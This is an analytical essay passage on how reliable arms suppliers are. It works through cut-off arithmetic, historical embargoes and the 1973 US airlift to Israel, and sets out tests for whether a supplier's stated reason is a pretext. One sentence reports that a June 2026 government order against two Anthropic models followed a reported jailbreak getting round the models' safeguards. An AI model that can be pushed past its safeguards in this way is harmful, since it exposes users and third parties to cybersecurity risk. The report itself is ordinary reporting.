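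### Comparing two suppliers

Suppose a capability with all its functions is worth 100 a year to the recipient. Supplier A withholds functions worth 15 and never interrupts the service, so it is worth 85. Supplier B withholds nothing, but each year there is a 10 per cent chance that it cuts the recipient off, which costs the recipient 200 in lost use and further damage. On average, B is worth

100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80.

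The recipient should choose A, although B is better in every year without a cut-off. B would become the better choice if the chance of a cut-off fell below 7.5 per cent, or if the loss from one fell below 150. A buyer who judges B by a short record will probably overrate it, because B has about a 59 per cent chance of going five years without a cut-off.

The recipient can also pay for an alternative, such as a stockpile, a second supplier or a factory of its own. This is worthwhile when the chance of a cut-off multiplied by the loss the alternative would prevent exceeds its price. With supplier B, an alternative that prevents the whole loss is worth 20 a year. At a price of 12, B and the alternative together are worth 88, which is more than A. An alternative that prevents only half the loss is worth 10 a year, so at a price of 12 the recipient should do without it and choose A.

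These sums assume a cut-off is equally likely in a quiet year and in a crisis. In practice, suppliers often cut a recipient off because it is at war or close to it, which is when it needs them most. Suppose a crisis comes in one year out of ten, and a cut-off costs 1,100 in a crisis year and 100 in any other. The average cost of a cut-off across all years is still 200, and B still cuts the recipient off in one year out of ten, but B's value depends heavily on whether the cut-offs come in crisis years.

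| | Cut-offs unrelated to crises | Half of cut-offs in crisis years | All cut-offs in crisis years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss with B | 20 | 60 | 110 |
| Average yearly value of B | 80 | 40 | −10 |
| Most the recipient should pay each year for a full alternative | 20 | 60 | 110 |

If cut-offs come mainly in crises, a recipient that multiplies the average chance of a cut-off by the average harm it causes would spend far too little on alternatives. It may also underestimate the value of what A withholds, since extra missile range is worth little in peacetime but a great deal during an invasion.

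The chance of a cut-off also depends partly on what the recipient does, because a supplier has less to gain from threatening a customer that can go elsewhere. The alternative may also have a supplier of its own. If there is a one-in-five chance that the alternative fails when B does, the most it is worth in the original example falls from 20 to 16.

### France and Israel, 1967–88

Israel ordered 50 Mirage 5J aircraft from France in April 1966, according to *Mirage 5*, a history of the aircraft by its manufacturer, Dassault Aviation. The Mirage 5 was a simplified attack version of the Mirage III, which Israel already flew, and 19FortyFive, a defence news site, says Dassault designed it partly to Israeli specifications. On 3 June 1967 President Charles de Gaulle imposed an arms embargo. He had warned Israel not to start a war, but Israel attacked Egypt two days later and won within a week,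 using the French aircraft it already had.

Dassault finished the 50 aircraft, but France kept them and later gave them to its own air force. An Israeli deputy defence minister, Zvi Tsur, tried to get them released, and only de Gaulle's veto reportedly stood in his way, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency. After Israel raided Beirut airport at the end of December 1968, de Gaulle made the embargo total. The Jerusalem Post dates this decision to 3 January 1969 and describes it as the step that did the real damage. Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, disclosed that France had offered to refund the $60 million Israel had deposited there for the aircraft, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. He had refused because he still hoped to get them, but Israel later accepted the money.

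The embargo failed to prevent the war. If de Gaulle mainly wanted better relations with the Arab world, as 19FortyFive suggests, the embargo served him well. In 1970 France agreed to sell about 110 Mirages to Libya. Other buyers don't seem to have minded much how France treated Israel, since Dassault went on to build 517 Mirage 5s for 11 countries and calls the model its most widely exported combat aircraft.

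Israel began by making spare parts for the jets it had. It then produced the Nesher, a close copy of the Mirage 5 that was in service by the 1973 war. The National Interest's *Kfir* says this involved some unofficial French help and documents stolen by Israeli agents. Building a tank took longer. Israel decided to make its own in 1970, after Britain declined to sell it the Chieftain, and the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Merkava and Armored Vehicles Directorate* says the first Merkava appeared nearly nine years later. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, attributes the growth of Israel's arms industry to uncertainty about foreign supplies and to the country's technical skills.

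Israel still depended on foreign suppliers. The Nesher's successor, the Kfir, had an American engine, so Israel needed American consent to export it, and in 1977 President Carter blocked a sale to Ecuador. American arms replaced French ones in much of Israel's forces. According to SIPRI, that relationship also involved embargoes and attempts to extract political concessions until the end of the 1980s. Israel eventually narrowed its aim to making the weapons it couldn't get abroad, and in 1987 it cancelled its Lavi fighter, largely because of the cost.

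About a year later France authorised its first official arms sale to Israel in 21 years, five jet engines for an updated Kfir. France had earlier cut Israel off, and the United States had replaced it as Israel's supplier. French officials told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that Israel had chosen the French engines over American ones because it didn't want to depend totally on American goodwill.

### The United States and Turkey, 1975–78

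Turkey invaded Cyprus in July 1974, after a coup there backed by Greece's military government. Turkish forces used American weapons, which American law allowed recipients to use only for purposes such as self-defence. Congress cut off military sales and aid to Turkey from 5 February 1975. President Ford opposed the embargo because Turkey was a NATO ally on the Soviet border.

President Johnson had warned Turkey of the rule in 1964, when he wrote to its prime minister, İsmet İnönü, that the United States could not agree to the use of American-supplied equipment for an intervention in Cyprus. By this standard, the United States acted fairly reliably in imposing the embargo. But the executive branch and Congress disagreed openly about enforcing the rule, so a Turkish planner in 1974 would have had trouble predicting the outcome.

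Congress wanted Turkey to withdraw its forces from northern Cyprus or at least make progress towards a settlement. Turkey did neither, and a week after the embargo began, Turkish Cypriot leaders proclaimed a separate federated state there. When the House of Representatives refused to lift the embargo in July 1975, Turkey suspended its defence agreement with the United States and took control of American installations on its territory. The United States depended on these installations, some of which monitored Soviet missile tests, and Turkey used that dependence as leverage. Congress relaxed the embargo that October and ended it in 1978.

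The embargo encouraged Turkey to build its own arms industry. Aselsan, founded in 1975 to make military radios, is now one of the country's largest arms companies. But Turkey continued to rely on the United States for major equipment. In the 1980s it chose the American F-16 as its main fighter and assembled most of the aircraft at home under licence. The assembly work gave Turkey more industrial skill, but it still needed American parts and permission.

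### Pakistan's F-16s, 1990–98

Pakistan received 40 F-16s in the 1980s, while it was helping the United States arm the Afghan resistance to the Soviet Union. It then ordered 71 more. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 allowed American military aid and sales to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this every year until 1989, although American officials had ample evidence of a weapons programme. In October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Bush didn't renew the certification.

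The manufacturer had built or was building 28 of the new aircraft, and these went into storage in the Arizona desert. Pakistan kept paying until 1993, reportedly because American officials had assured it that the payments would help secure delivery. It paid about $658 million in all. In 1995 Congress released other equipment Pakistan had bought, but not the aircraft. The two governments settled the dispute in December 1998, and the United States agreed to provide about $325 million in cash and up to $140 million in goods, including wheat.

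The case is hard to classify because the United States enforced a published law after spending five years giving Pakistan reason to think it would not. The cut-off looks predictable from the statute alone, but someone who had also noticed that certification depended on Pakistan's usefulness in Afghanistan might have predicted it even better. Whether one judges by the statute or by how it was applied, the United States' decision to keep Pakistan's payments is harder to defend.

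The cut-off didn't stop Pakistan's nuclear programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, shortly after India did. Losing the aircraft may have slowed its armed forces or deterred some other country from pursuing nuclear weapons, but the policy failed to secure its stated condition that Pakistan should have no nuclear device.

Pakistan turned to China, and in 1999 the two countries agreed to develop a light fighter, the JF-17, which entered Pakistani service in 2007. Like the Kfir, the JF-17 used an engine from a third country, Russia, so its delivery also depended on Russian consent. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan again and lifted its sanctions. Pakistan then ordered new F-16s and has operated both American and Chinese aircraft ever since.

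### Swiss ammunition for Ukraine, 2022

In April 2022 Germany decided to give Ukraine its retired Gepard anti-aircraft guns, which are useful against drones. Much of the guns' 35-millimetre ammunition came from Switzerland, and Germany had promised not to pass it on without Swiss consent. Switzerland refused consent that month and again in November, when Germany asked to transfer about 12,400 rounds. Swiss law barred arms exports to a country at war, and the government said neutrality required it to treat both sides equally.

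Switzerland withheld no delivery from Germany itself. It wanted to uphold its own law and neutrality, not to change German policy, and it succeeded. It was entirely reliable in the sense defined above, because it enforced a condition that Germany had accepted when it bought the ammunition.

Germany still looked for another source. Rheinmetall, a German company whose Swiss subsidiary made this kind of ammunition, set up a production line in Germany. In February 2023 it received an order for 300,000 rounds, and the first reached Ukraine that September, about 17 months after the original refusal. The refusal also hurt Switzerland's standing with other European buyers and led its parliament to debate looser rules on re-export.

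A buyer may therefore leave a reliable supplier if a known condition turns out to be more of a burden than the buyer expected. For decades the Swiss condition had almost no effect on Germany, because Germany did not want to send the ammunition to a country at war.

### How easily a buyer can switch

American officials often justify arms sales by saying that if the United States doesn't sell, someone else will. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) finds this claim too simple. A recipient's ability to leave a supplier depends on how urgent its military threats are, what it can make at home, how many suppliers it already has, who else sells a comparable product, and whether it can maintain and integrate that product.

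Small arms are easy to replace because many countries make them. Advanced fighter aircraft are harder to replace because very few countries make them, and a new type needs its own parts, training and maintenance. A recipient that turns to a rival supplier may also lose support for the equipment it already has. If it received the original weapons as aid, it may be unable to afford a replacement. Holding weapons from several suppliers reduces the danger of a cut-off, but each type then needs separate stocks and training.

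The four cases fit this account fairly well. Germany could replace the ammunition quickly because one of its own companies knew how to make it. Israel could copy a Mirage but still needed an American engine for the next aircraft. Turkey belonged to NATO and had built its forces around American equipment, so changing supplier would have been expensive. Its bases gave it a better way to respond. Pakistan was willing to buy from China, an option that wasn't open to Israel or Turkey in the same way.

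The Stimson Center expects a narrow suspension to drive away fewer customers than a full embargo, because an embargo forces a recipient that won't change its conduct to buy elsewhere. It also points out that the official argument is contradictory, since American arms can't give Washington much influence over customers who can easily replace them.

Buyers can prepare for a cut-off. HCSS, a Dutch research centre, notes that Gulf states gain leverage by diversifying their suppliers. Some buyers ask for offsets, which are side agreements that give their own industries work or technology as part of an arms purchase. But Spindel writes in *Defense offsets and political leverage* that only a small group of states with advanced manufacturing can use offsets to gain lasting power in arms production. States have also sought alternatives outside the arms trade. The European Union, for instance, built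 the Galileo satellite system to avoid depending on GPS.

Fear of losing customers can keep a supplier from restricting access. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?* (2026) argues that Washington avoids putting conditions on military aid because its partners can credibly threaten to turn to other powers. During the Cold War, many of them had no other power to turn to. The paper considers conditional aid the most effective way to influence partners and says the research is clear on this, but the findings of the studies below are more mixed.

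### How often arms supply changes behaviour

The most detailed count of attempts to use arms supply as leverage is still an old one. Sislin (1994), in *Arms as Influence*, collected 191 attempts by the United States between 1950 and 1992 to make recipients comply with its wishes. He coded each as a success or a failure and tested 16 possible explanations with a logit model, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of success. Attempts succeeded more often when:

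- Washington used promises or rewards
- it wanted a change in foreign policy
- the recipient had a civilian government
- the United States supplied more of the recipient's arms
- the attempt came in the first half of the Cold War, when American power was generally greater.

Eighty of the attempts succeeded, or 42 per cent, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants far fewer arms sales. It objects that 30 of these successes were really purchases. The United States used arms to obtain military bases in 20 cases and raw materials in five, and to persuade countries to buy more American weapons in another five. Excluding these 30 cases, Cato puts the success rate at 31 per cent.

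This correction is too severe. The 31 per cent figure comes from removing 30 successes from both the successes and the total, which leaves 50 out of 161. Any failed attempts to buy bases or raw materials stay in the total and count against arms as leverage. A fair figure would leave out those failures too, and would be at least 31 per cent and probably higher. It is also debatable whether bases should count as a mere purchase, since Turkey's response in 1975 showed how much access to them could matter.

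Cato also describes how the Reagan administration tried to influence votes at the United Nations. The administration began tracking votes in 1986 and cut aid in roughly 20 cases over the next two years, but researchers found no link between changes in American support and how recipients voted. The finding concerns aid in general, not arms specifically, and UN votes are often symbolic, so a government that resists pressure over a vote might still give in when it needs ammunition.

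More recent work looks at military aid as a whole. Sullivan's *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?* summarises a 2011 study she wrote with Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li, which compared American military aid with how much foreign governments cooperated with the United States between 1990 and 2004. Governments that received aid cooperated less than those that received none. Some became more cooperative as their aid increased, but formal allies were less likely to do so.

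The study also found that US aid often rose after a recipient became less cooperative and fell after it became more so, so Washington wasn't using aid as a reward or punishment. Sullivan thinks this best fits what she calls reverse leverage, in which the supplier needs the recipient's bases, intelligence or oil so much that it can't risk punishing defiance. Another explanation is that the United States spends most on governments that are hard to persuade. Their low cooperation would then be a reason for the aid rather than a result of it, and it is hard to tell which from the study's correlations.

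A recipient may also gain leverage from its supplier's wish to seem reliable. *Arms for influence?* (Spindel 2023) uses American archives to describe a tactic it calls loyalty coercion. The recipient complains that its supplier is mistreating or abandoning a loyal friend. The supplier, fearing that its other partners will expect the same treatment, sends more or better weapons. The tactic works only if the supplier believes its commitments are connected and its other partners see their position as similar to the recipient's. In the 1960s American officials worried about complaints from West Germany because other European allies would have taken them as a warning. They worried less about complaints from Israel, because those allies didn't see Israel's situation as similar to their own.

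A good record helps too. In Spindel's two main cases, Taiwan used the tactic successfully during the Cold War and Pakistan did not. She therefore doubts that arms give a supplier much leverage. Two cases can't show how common this is, but they suggest that recipients can exploit a supplier that is anxious to protect its reputation for reliability.

### Cut-offs that never happen

All these counts may understate the supplier's influence, because a threat that works leaves no cut-off to count. A heavily dependent recipient may change its plans after a private warning or even before one. When the United States pressed Israel to stop selling arms to China, it did not need to suspend the $2 billion a year it was giving Israel in military aid. Cato quotes an Israeli official as saying that Israel would end the sales if the United States demanded it.

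Suppose there are 100 disputes between suppliers and recipients. In 60 of them, the recipient gives way after a private warning that nobody records. In the other 40, the supplier makes a public threat, and ten recipients give way. The supplier cuts off the remaining 30, and three of them give way. A researcher who studies only the cut-offs finds a success rate of 10 per cent. One who includes all the public threats finds 32.5 per cent. The rate across all 100 disputes is 73 per cent.

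*Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) makes a similar point about military crises. States consider what they know about each other's power and interests before they enter a crisis, so the crises that occur aren't a random sample of disputes. Similarly, most recipients that suffer cut-offs knew the danger and went ahead anyway. Turkey cared more about Cyprus than about American arms, and Pakistan cared more about its bomb than about F-16s.

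The bias can also overstate suppliers' influence. If 50 of the 60 recipients that gave way privately would have done what the supplier wanted anyway, the supplier changed the outcome in only 23 disputes. Suppliers also avoid demands they expect recipients to reject, which raises the success rate of the demands they do make. Sislin's count is less vulnerable to bias than a study of embargoes alone because it includes promises and rewards, but no data set can include every case in which a recipient anticipated a request and complied before anyone made it.

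A supplier may also want things that a count of concessions does not cover. In *Military statecraft power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships*, Krause (1991) separates the bargaining power that suppliers seek from structural and hegemonic power, and finds that earlier research had not handled these distinctions well. A supplier that fails to win a concession may still have shaped how the recipient's army trains and whom it can fight alongside.

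### Arms and alliances

A supplier's choice between arms and an alliance also affects who ends up in these studies. Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper (2016), in *To arm or to ally?*, argue that a great power wants to protect its clients without being dragged into their wars. It therefore considers how closely a client's main threats match its own, and whether the client could deter or defeat its main adversary alone. Their theory predicts four outcomes:

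| | Client is militarily weaker than its adversary | Client can hold its own |
|---|---|---|
| Security interests match closely | Defence treaty and major arms supplies | Defence treaty without major arms supplies |
| Security interests match only in part | Major arms supplies without an unconditional treaty | Neither |

They define major supplies, which they call "costly arms", as transfers with at least two of three features: a large share of the supplier's military transfers, offensive weapons, and a standing arrangement for future deliveries. A patron pays most of the cost of arms when it provides them. A treaty burdens the patron later, if it has to fight or damages its reputation by refusing. The patron can also increase, reduce or stop arms transfers more easily than treaty commitments.

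In 2015, the 32 treaty allies of the United States received only 2 per cent of its foreign military financing, the money it gives other states to buy American weapons. More than 90 per cent went to five countries that were not treaty allies: Israel, Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan and Iraq. If the theory is right, much of this aid goes to partners whose interests differ from Washington's. That would help explain why Sullivan and her colleagues found less cooperation among recipients, even if the aid did not reduce cooperation.

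The same problem affects a finding that Cato uses against arms sales. A study covering 1950 to 1995 found that states which received American arms without a treaty were significantly more likely to be attacked. The weapons may have provoked their neighbours. But the theory also predicts that a great power will arm clients that are already in danger, and these would be attacked more often whatever they received.

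The United States made a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1954 and also supplied it with arms. In the 1970s the United States wanted better relations with China, and in 1979 it recognised the government in Beijing and began ending the treaty. It kept selling arms to Taiwan, partly because the sales committed it to less than the treaty did. *How can Donald Trump reassure nervous U.S. allies?* (Cooper, Yarhi-Milo and Lanoszka, 2017) describes later American sales of fighters and air defence missiles as a way of reassuring Taiwan.

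Yarhi-Milo and colleagues tested their theory on Taiwan and Israel, neither of which had a credible alternative to the United States at the time. This made American decisions easier to study but left out recipients like Pakistan that could turn to another great power. A treaty doesn't guarantee a supply of arms. Turkey had been in NATO for more than twenty years when Congress imposed the embargo. The alliance obliged the United States to help Turkey if it was attacked, but not to arm it for a war in Cyprus.

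## The reasons suppliers give, and how to test them

When Congress cut off arms to Turkey in 1975, it cited a law that Turkey had broken. Suppliers usually give a reason like this, and the recipient needs to know whether it is the real one, because the real reason determines what would end the restriction. For example, a recipient that believes its supplier is short of missiles will wait for production to catch up, but waiting will not end the restriction if the supplier actually wants a political concession.

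### Seven common reasons

| Reason | Instance | What should end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | The United States altered Ukraine's HIMARS launchers so that they could not fire longer-range missiles. | The rival shows that it will tolerate the weapon |
| Law | Switzerland refused to let Germany pass ammunition to a country at war. | The law changes or the war ends |
| Civilian harm | In May 2024 the United States held back 2,000-pound bombs from Israel, which planned to attack Rafah, a city full of displaced people. | The recipient changes its plans or the fighting stops |
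| Protection of secrets | In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme, saying that the Russian S-400 air defence system Turkey had bought could gather intelligence on the aircraft. | The recipient gives up the Russian system |
| The supplier's own stocks | In July 2025 the United States paused some munitions for Ukraine. | Production refills the stocks |
| Technical or logistical difficulty | In October 1973 American officials told Israel they were struggling to find charter aircraft for its ammunition. | Someone finds transport |
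| Breach of contract | In 2025 Microsoft disabled some services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. | The customer stops the forbidden use |

Several reasons can be true at once. Microsoft reviewed the Israeli ministry's use of its cloud under its standard terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so the suspected surveillance would both breach the contract and harm civilians. Some reasons don't fit any row of the table exactly. According to Chavez, the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models followed a reported jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that officials feared created serious cybersecurity risks.

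A stated reason can also be true and still be a pretext, meaning that it is not why the supplier acted. When the United States cut off Pakistan's F-16s, it cited Pakistan's nuclear programme. The programme was real, but it had existed for years while American arms kept arriving.

One way to identify a pretext is to ask whether the supplier would have done the same without the stated reason. This test can mislead when a supplier has two good reasons and either would have been enough. The supplier would have done the same if only one of them had applied, so the test wrongly classes each as a pretext. Practical obstacles are also hard to classify, since a supplier may face a real one but make little effort to remove it because the delay suits its policy.

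### Four tests for a pretext

An outsider can ask four questions about a stated reason:

1. Does it fit the timing of the restriction?
2. Does the supplier apply it to like cases?
3. Does the restriction end when the reason does?
4. Do the supplier's internal records agree with its public statements?

A supplier that needs a pretext will choose one that fits the timing of its restriction, so a good fit is only weak evidence that the reason is genuine. Suppose nine in ten genuine reasons fit the timing, and so do six in ten pretexts. A recipient that starts with even odds should then move only to 3 to 2 that the reason is genuine if it fits, and to 4 to 1 that it is a pretext if it doesn't.

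The second test depends on which cases count as alike. Turkey could point out that Washington approved a sale of F-35s to Greece in January 2024 even though Greece owned Russian S-300 air defence missiles. American officials could answer that the S-300 is older than the system Turkey bought. Both statements are true, and the comparison doesn't settle the matter unless someone knows how much more information the newer system's radar could collect about the F-35.

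Restrictions often end for several reasons at once, which weakens the third test. President Trump released the 2,000-pound bombs to Israel in January 2025, a few days after he took office and a ceasefire began in Gaza. He may have done so because a real concern for civilians had become less pressing, because he had never shared that concern, or both.

Internal records are usually the best evidence, but they come out late. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003) noted that thirty years after the 1973 war, the American government was still withholding almost all of its crisis committee's minutes on the war. Officials also argue, flatter and shift blame in private, so a transcript is more reliable evidence of what someone said than of why they said it.

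### The resupply of Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, but American military aircraft did not begin bringing supplies to Israel until 14 October. Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, and James Schlesinger, the secretary of defence, have taken most of the blame for the delay. Historians can now follow their arguments almost hour by hour, because the State Department has published many of the documents in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, including in the volume on the war edited by Howland, Daigle and Keefer, and other archives have released minutes and telephone transcripts.

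The chronology below relies mainly on the OSD Historical Office's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, an account by the Pentagon's own historians.

| Date | Inside the American government | What Israel heard |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 October | Kissinger and Schlesinger expect a quick Israeli victory. Kissinger rules out using American aircraft. | It may collect missiles and bomb racks in its own airliners |
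| 9 October | Kissinger plans to send ammunition now, and tanks and most aircraft after the battle. | The United States will replace all its aircraft and tank losses |
| 10–11 October | Airlines refuse to fly charters. Schlesinger has three large military transports prepared to fly as far as the Azores. | It should try to charter American civilian aircraft |
| 12 October | Schlesinger believes only a military airlift will work. | Schlesinger reports great difficulty with charters; Kissinger blames the Pentagon |
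| 13 October | President Nixon wants a full airlift. Portugal agrees to let the aircraft refuel. | American military aircraft will come, landing at night |

On the morning of 9 October 1973, Israel's ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, told Kissinger that Israel had lost 49 aircraft and about 500 tanks. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973), Kissinger then told the crisis committee that it could meet Israel's requests, deny them, meet them in part or "obfuscate". He was inclined to send "consumables", such as ammunition and missiles, and to schedule heavy equipment for delivery after the war. An options paper attached to the minutes set out the same policy of promising to replace tanks and aircraft but delivering none during the battle.

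Nixon seemed more willing to help. In the White House *Memorandum of Conversation* of a meeting at 4:45 that afternoon, he said Israel must not be allowed to lose and asked about "sneaking in planes and tanks". Kissinger thought they could wait two days. At 5:35, Kissinger telephoned Schlesinger. In the transcript, the National Security Archive's *TELCON* (1973), he said that if they judged Israel did not need the tanks for the current fighting, the president wanted to promise replacements but have them arrive after it stopped. Kissinger added that the president did not want Schlesinger to tell the Israelis. The meeting's record contains no such instruction. Nixon may have given it at another moment, or Kissinger may have presented his own plan as the president's.

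About half an hour later Kissinger met Dinitz and gave him the promise. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency quotes Kissinger as repeating "formally" that the United States would replace all the losses. The promise helped Israel at once. As Kissinger had predicted that morning, the Israeli army could now send into battle the tanks and aircraft it had been holding in reserve. But Israel was using up its reserves without knowing when the United States planned to deliver the replacements.

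#### Three explanations for the delay

Some writers hold Kissinger responsible for the delay. An account republished by the Canadian Institute for Jewish Research says the United States delayed the resupply while it negotiated with Moscow. The plan of 9 October and the White House *Memorandum of Conversation* of 13 October both support the charge that the delay was deliberate. In the memorandum, Kissinger said the administration had needed to show the Israelis that they depended on the United States to win. He also wanted the Arab states to turn to Washington for a settlement, and feared that visible American aid to Israel would drive them away.

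In Kissinger's defence, Mosaic's *Henry Kissinger Didn't Betray Israel During the Yom Kippur War* (2019) points out that he obtained the guarantee of replacements on the day Israel revealed its losses, and that Israel did not say it was running out of basic ammunition until 12 and 13 October. Delay had suited his diplomacy on 9 October, but by 12 October he had a strong motive to speed up deliveries, because his plan for a ceasefire required the Israeli army to be advancing.

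Kissinger blamed the Pentagon. Late on 12 October, with Dinitz still in his office, he telephoned Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, and said the Defense Department had been stalling for four days. He particularly suspected Schlesinger's deputy, William Clements, who had founded an oil-drilling company and still owned about $100 million of its shares. The charge had some basis. Schlesinger had recommended delaying the resupply on the first day, when he thought Israel would win easily and worried about America's reputation as an honest broker. Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft, said the Pentagon had shown no enthusiasm until 11 October.

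Schlesinger called the charge untrue when Kissinger put it to him. He later told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that national policy in the first week had been to let Israel have consumables if it carried them in its own or hired aircraft. In his view, the department had therefore followed the policy, which rested on the belief that Israel would manage by itself.

Transport was also a real problem. El Al, the Israeli airline, had only eight suitable aircraft, all passenger jets with doors too small to load missile crates easily. A television crew filmed one of them at a naval air station in Virginia. The Institute for Palestine Studies' *The US Arms Supply to Israel during the October War* reports that sailors there had covered the plane's Israeli markings with paper and tape and painted over them. American airlines did not want to risk their crews in a war zone or anger Arab governments.

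A military airlift was also difficult because loaded transports needed to refuel on the way, and the Air Force had too few crews trained to do this in flight. Most European allies feared an oil embargo and closed their bases and airspace to the operation, which left Lajes, an air base in the Portuguese Azores. *Telegram 202479 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Portugal* (1973) requested permission to use the base. Portugal agreed on 13 October, after the Nixon administration promised to oppose a bill restricting exports to Portugal. Crosswinds then delayed the first aircraft for a few more hours.

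#### Applying the four tests

Israel heard two explanations for the delay: that charter aircraft were hard to find, and that the Pentagon was obstructing the president's orders.

The shortage of charters cannot explain why Washington chose the low-profile plan. Kissinger refused to use American aircraft on 7 October, and the Pentagon began seeking charters for Israel only on about 10 October. The plan failed over the next three days because airlines refused to provide the charters.

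On 9 October Kissinger also wanted to hold back most of the F-4 fighters, along with the tanks, even though an F-4 needs no charter because it can fly to Israel if a tanker aircraft refuels it. In the telephone call that afternoon, Schlesinger warned that the jets had Air Force markings and that everyone would see the United States was delivering them. Kissinger asked whether he could arrange something else. Lack of transport explains only the limits on cargo, but visibility explains those and the limits on the jets.

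The restriction also ended while the stated reason was still in force. The airlines never agreed to fly the cargo, and as late as 14 October Kissinger hoped to replace the military airlift with charters within a day. Nixon refused because he expected as much blame for sending three aircraft as for sending three hundred. The airlift flew 566 missions and carried 22,395 tons in 33 days. Other circumstances had changed by the time the restriction ended: Washington had discovered a large Soviet airlift to Egypt and Syria, Kissinger's attempt to arrange a ceasefire had failed, and Israel had said it was running short of ammunition.

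The unspoken reason, Kissinger's fear of Arab anger, also still applied. The fear was well founded, since Arab oil producers announced cuts in output on 17 October and soon stopped selling to the United States. The government lifted the restriction because other considerations had come to outweigh that fear.

On the fourth test, the records contradict what Kissinger told Israel. On the night of 12 October he told Dinitz that deliveries were slow because the Pentagon was stalling. The next day he complained to the crisis committee that the airlines should have been forced to fly. But he had himself prevented the Pentagon from activating the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a programme that would have compelled them to, because using it would have drawn attention to the aid. At the same meeting he planned to send Egypt a note saying that the United States had been restrained.

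Schlesinger's account also has a weak point, his statement to that meeting that the Israelis had never reported shortages. Yet in the minutes of 9 October, Kissinger told him and the others that Israel especially needed anti-tank ammunition, and Schlesinger himself said the Israelis might run out of ammunition without help. Perhaps he lacked a clear statement of how soon that might happen. The Americans estimated that Israel had about two weeks' supply, and Israeli officials had first hidden their difficulties and then exaggerated them.

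Kissinger may have believed there was sabotage. He repeated the charge to Haig and then to Schlesinger after midnight, in calls that do not seem to have been for Dinitz's benefit. Burr warns, however, that Kissinger later published his own edited transcripts of his telephone calls, and that the words "massive sabotage", which a biographer had already quoted from another record, do not appear in them.

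#### What the record settles

The documents show that Kissinger chose a low-profile operation, planned to deliver most heavy equipment after the fighting, and opposed a large military airlift longer than Schlesinger did. They also show that the airlines refused and that Portugal's consent took time to obtain. The charge that the Pentagon caused the delay by sabotage has little support. The Pentagon's historians conclude that Kissinger used the department as a scapegoat. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the minutes quoted above support it, and so does the fact that air force commanders began planning an airlift on 7 October without waiting for an order.

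Kissinger and nearly everyone around him expected Israel to win within days, partly because Israeli officials told them so, and the plan to deliver tanks late was based on a judgement that Israel did not need them yet. So the documents don't support the harshest reading of Kissinger either, that he knowingly withheld arms from an ally close to defeat.

It is less clear why Washington changed course so quickly. Nixon claimed to have given Schlesinger a direct order, but there is no known transcript of that conversation, and his diary shows only a one-minute call on 12 October. Burr thought Dinitz might have hinted at nuclear weapons in a private talk with Kissinger on 9 October. Kissinger later called this nonsense, and the Pentagon's historians found no document to support it. Historians also don't know how much the delay affected the fighting. Israeli forces were within artillery range of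 Damascus on 12 October, before the first American transport had taken off.

### The pause in munitions for Ukraine, July 2025

At the start of July 2025 the Pentagon stopped some deliveries to Ukraine and said it was reviewing its stockpiles. Its spokesman would not say which weapons the pause covered, when it had begun or who had recommended it, according to Defense One's *Pentagon confirms it's holding up weapons promised to Ukraine* (2025). In a letter of 3 July, U.S. senators listed six kinds of weapon reportedly affected, including Patriot air defence interceptors, 155-millimetre shells and GMLRS guided rockets.

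The reason fits the timing fairly well. American forces had fired Patriot interceptors at Iranian missiles in June, and the review was already under way. But the US had interrupted aid before. The War Horse, a news site on military affairs, lists a general pause that President Trump ordered on 3 March, days after he quarrelled with Ukraine's president in the White House. Latin Times' *Top Defense Officials Question Hegseth's Order to Delay Ukraine Weapons* cites an NBC News report that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had also halted shipments twice earlier in the year, and that the government reversed both decisions within days. If a supplier keeps stopping deliveries to one recipient on different grounds, it may have a more lasting reason than the ones it gives.

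*Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Schlesinger to President Nixon* reported that the 1973 airlift to Israel had cut the American war reserve of one type of tank round for Europe by 16 per cent, and that replacing those rounds would take about ten months. Washington accepted that reduction. Low stocks therefore do not by themselves compel a supplier to stop, and a government that cites them is also judging whose needs come first.

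Some deliveries resumed about a week later, including 155-millimetre shells and guided rockets, according to Fortune (2025). No factory could have refilled the stocks in a week, so someone in the government must have decided to send them anyway. The explanation may still have been sound for the Patriot interceptors, which are scarcer and take longer to make.

The evidence from inside the government is second-hand. The Kyiv Independent's *'Disingenuous' Hegseth paused Ukraine weapons* (2025) cites an NBC News report that a military assessment had found the shipment would not endanger American readiness. AlterNet's *'Made up': Trump def sec ripped for 'unilateral' decision* quotes wording that some stocks of precision munitions were low but "not yet beyond critical minimums". This contradicts a claim that the United States had run out of weapons to spare, but it is consistent with an official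 wanting to act before stocks reached the minimum.

CNN also reported that Hegseth had not told senior White House officials about the pause (Kohanets, 2025, *Pentagon Reportedly Halts Key Ukraine Munitions Without Notifying White House*). If so, the reversal shows that the White House disagreed with him, but not that he was insincere. Most likely, stocks really had fallen, and officials who already wanted to send Ukraine less treated this as reason enough for the pause. Confirming this would require the assessment itself and the memos around it.

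### The prosecutor's email

The United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), in February 2025, and by May he had lost his Microsoft-hosted email. Three different parties have since been named as the cause of the loss.

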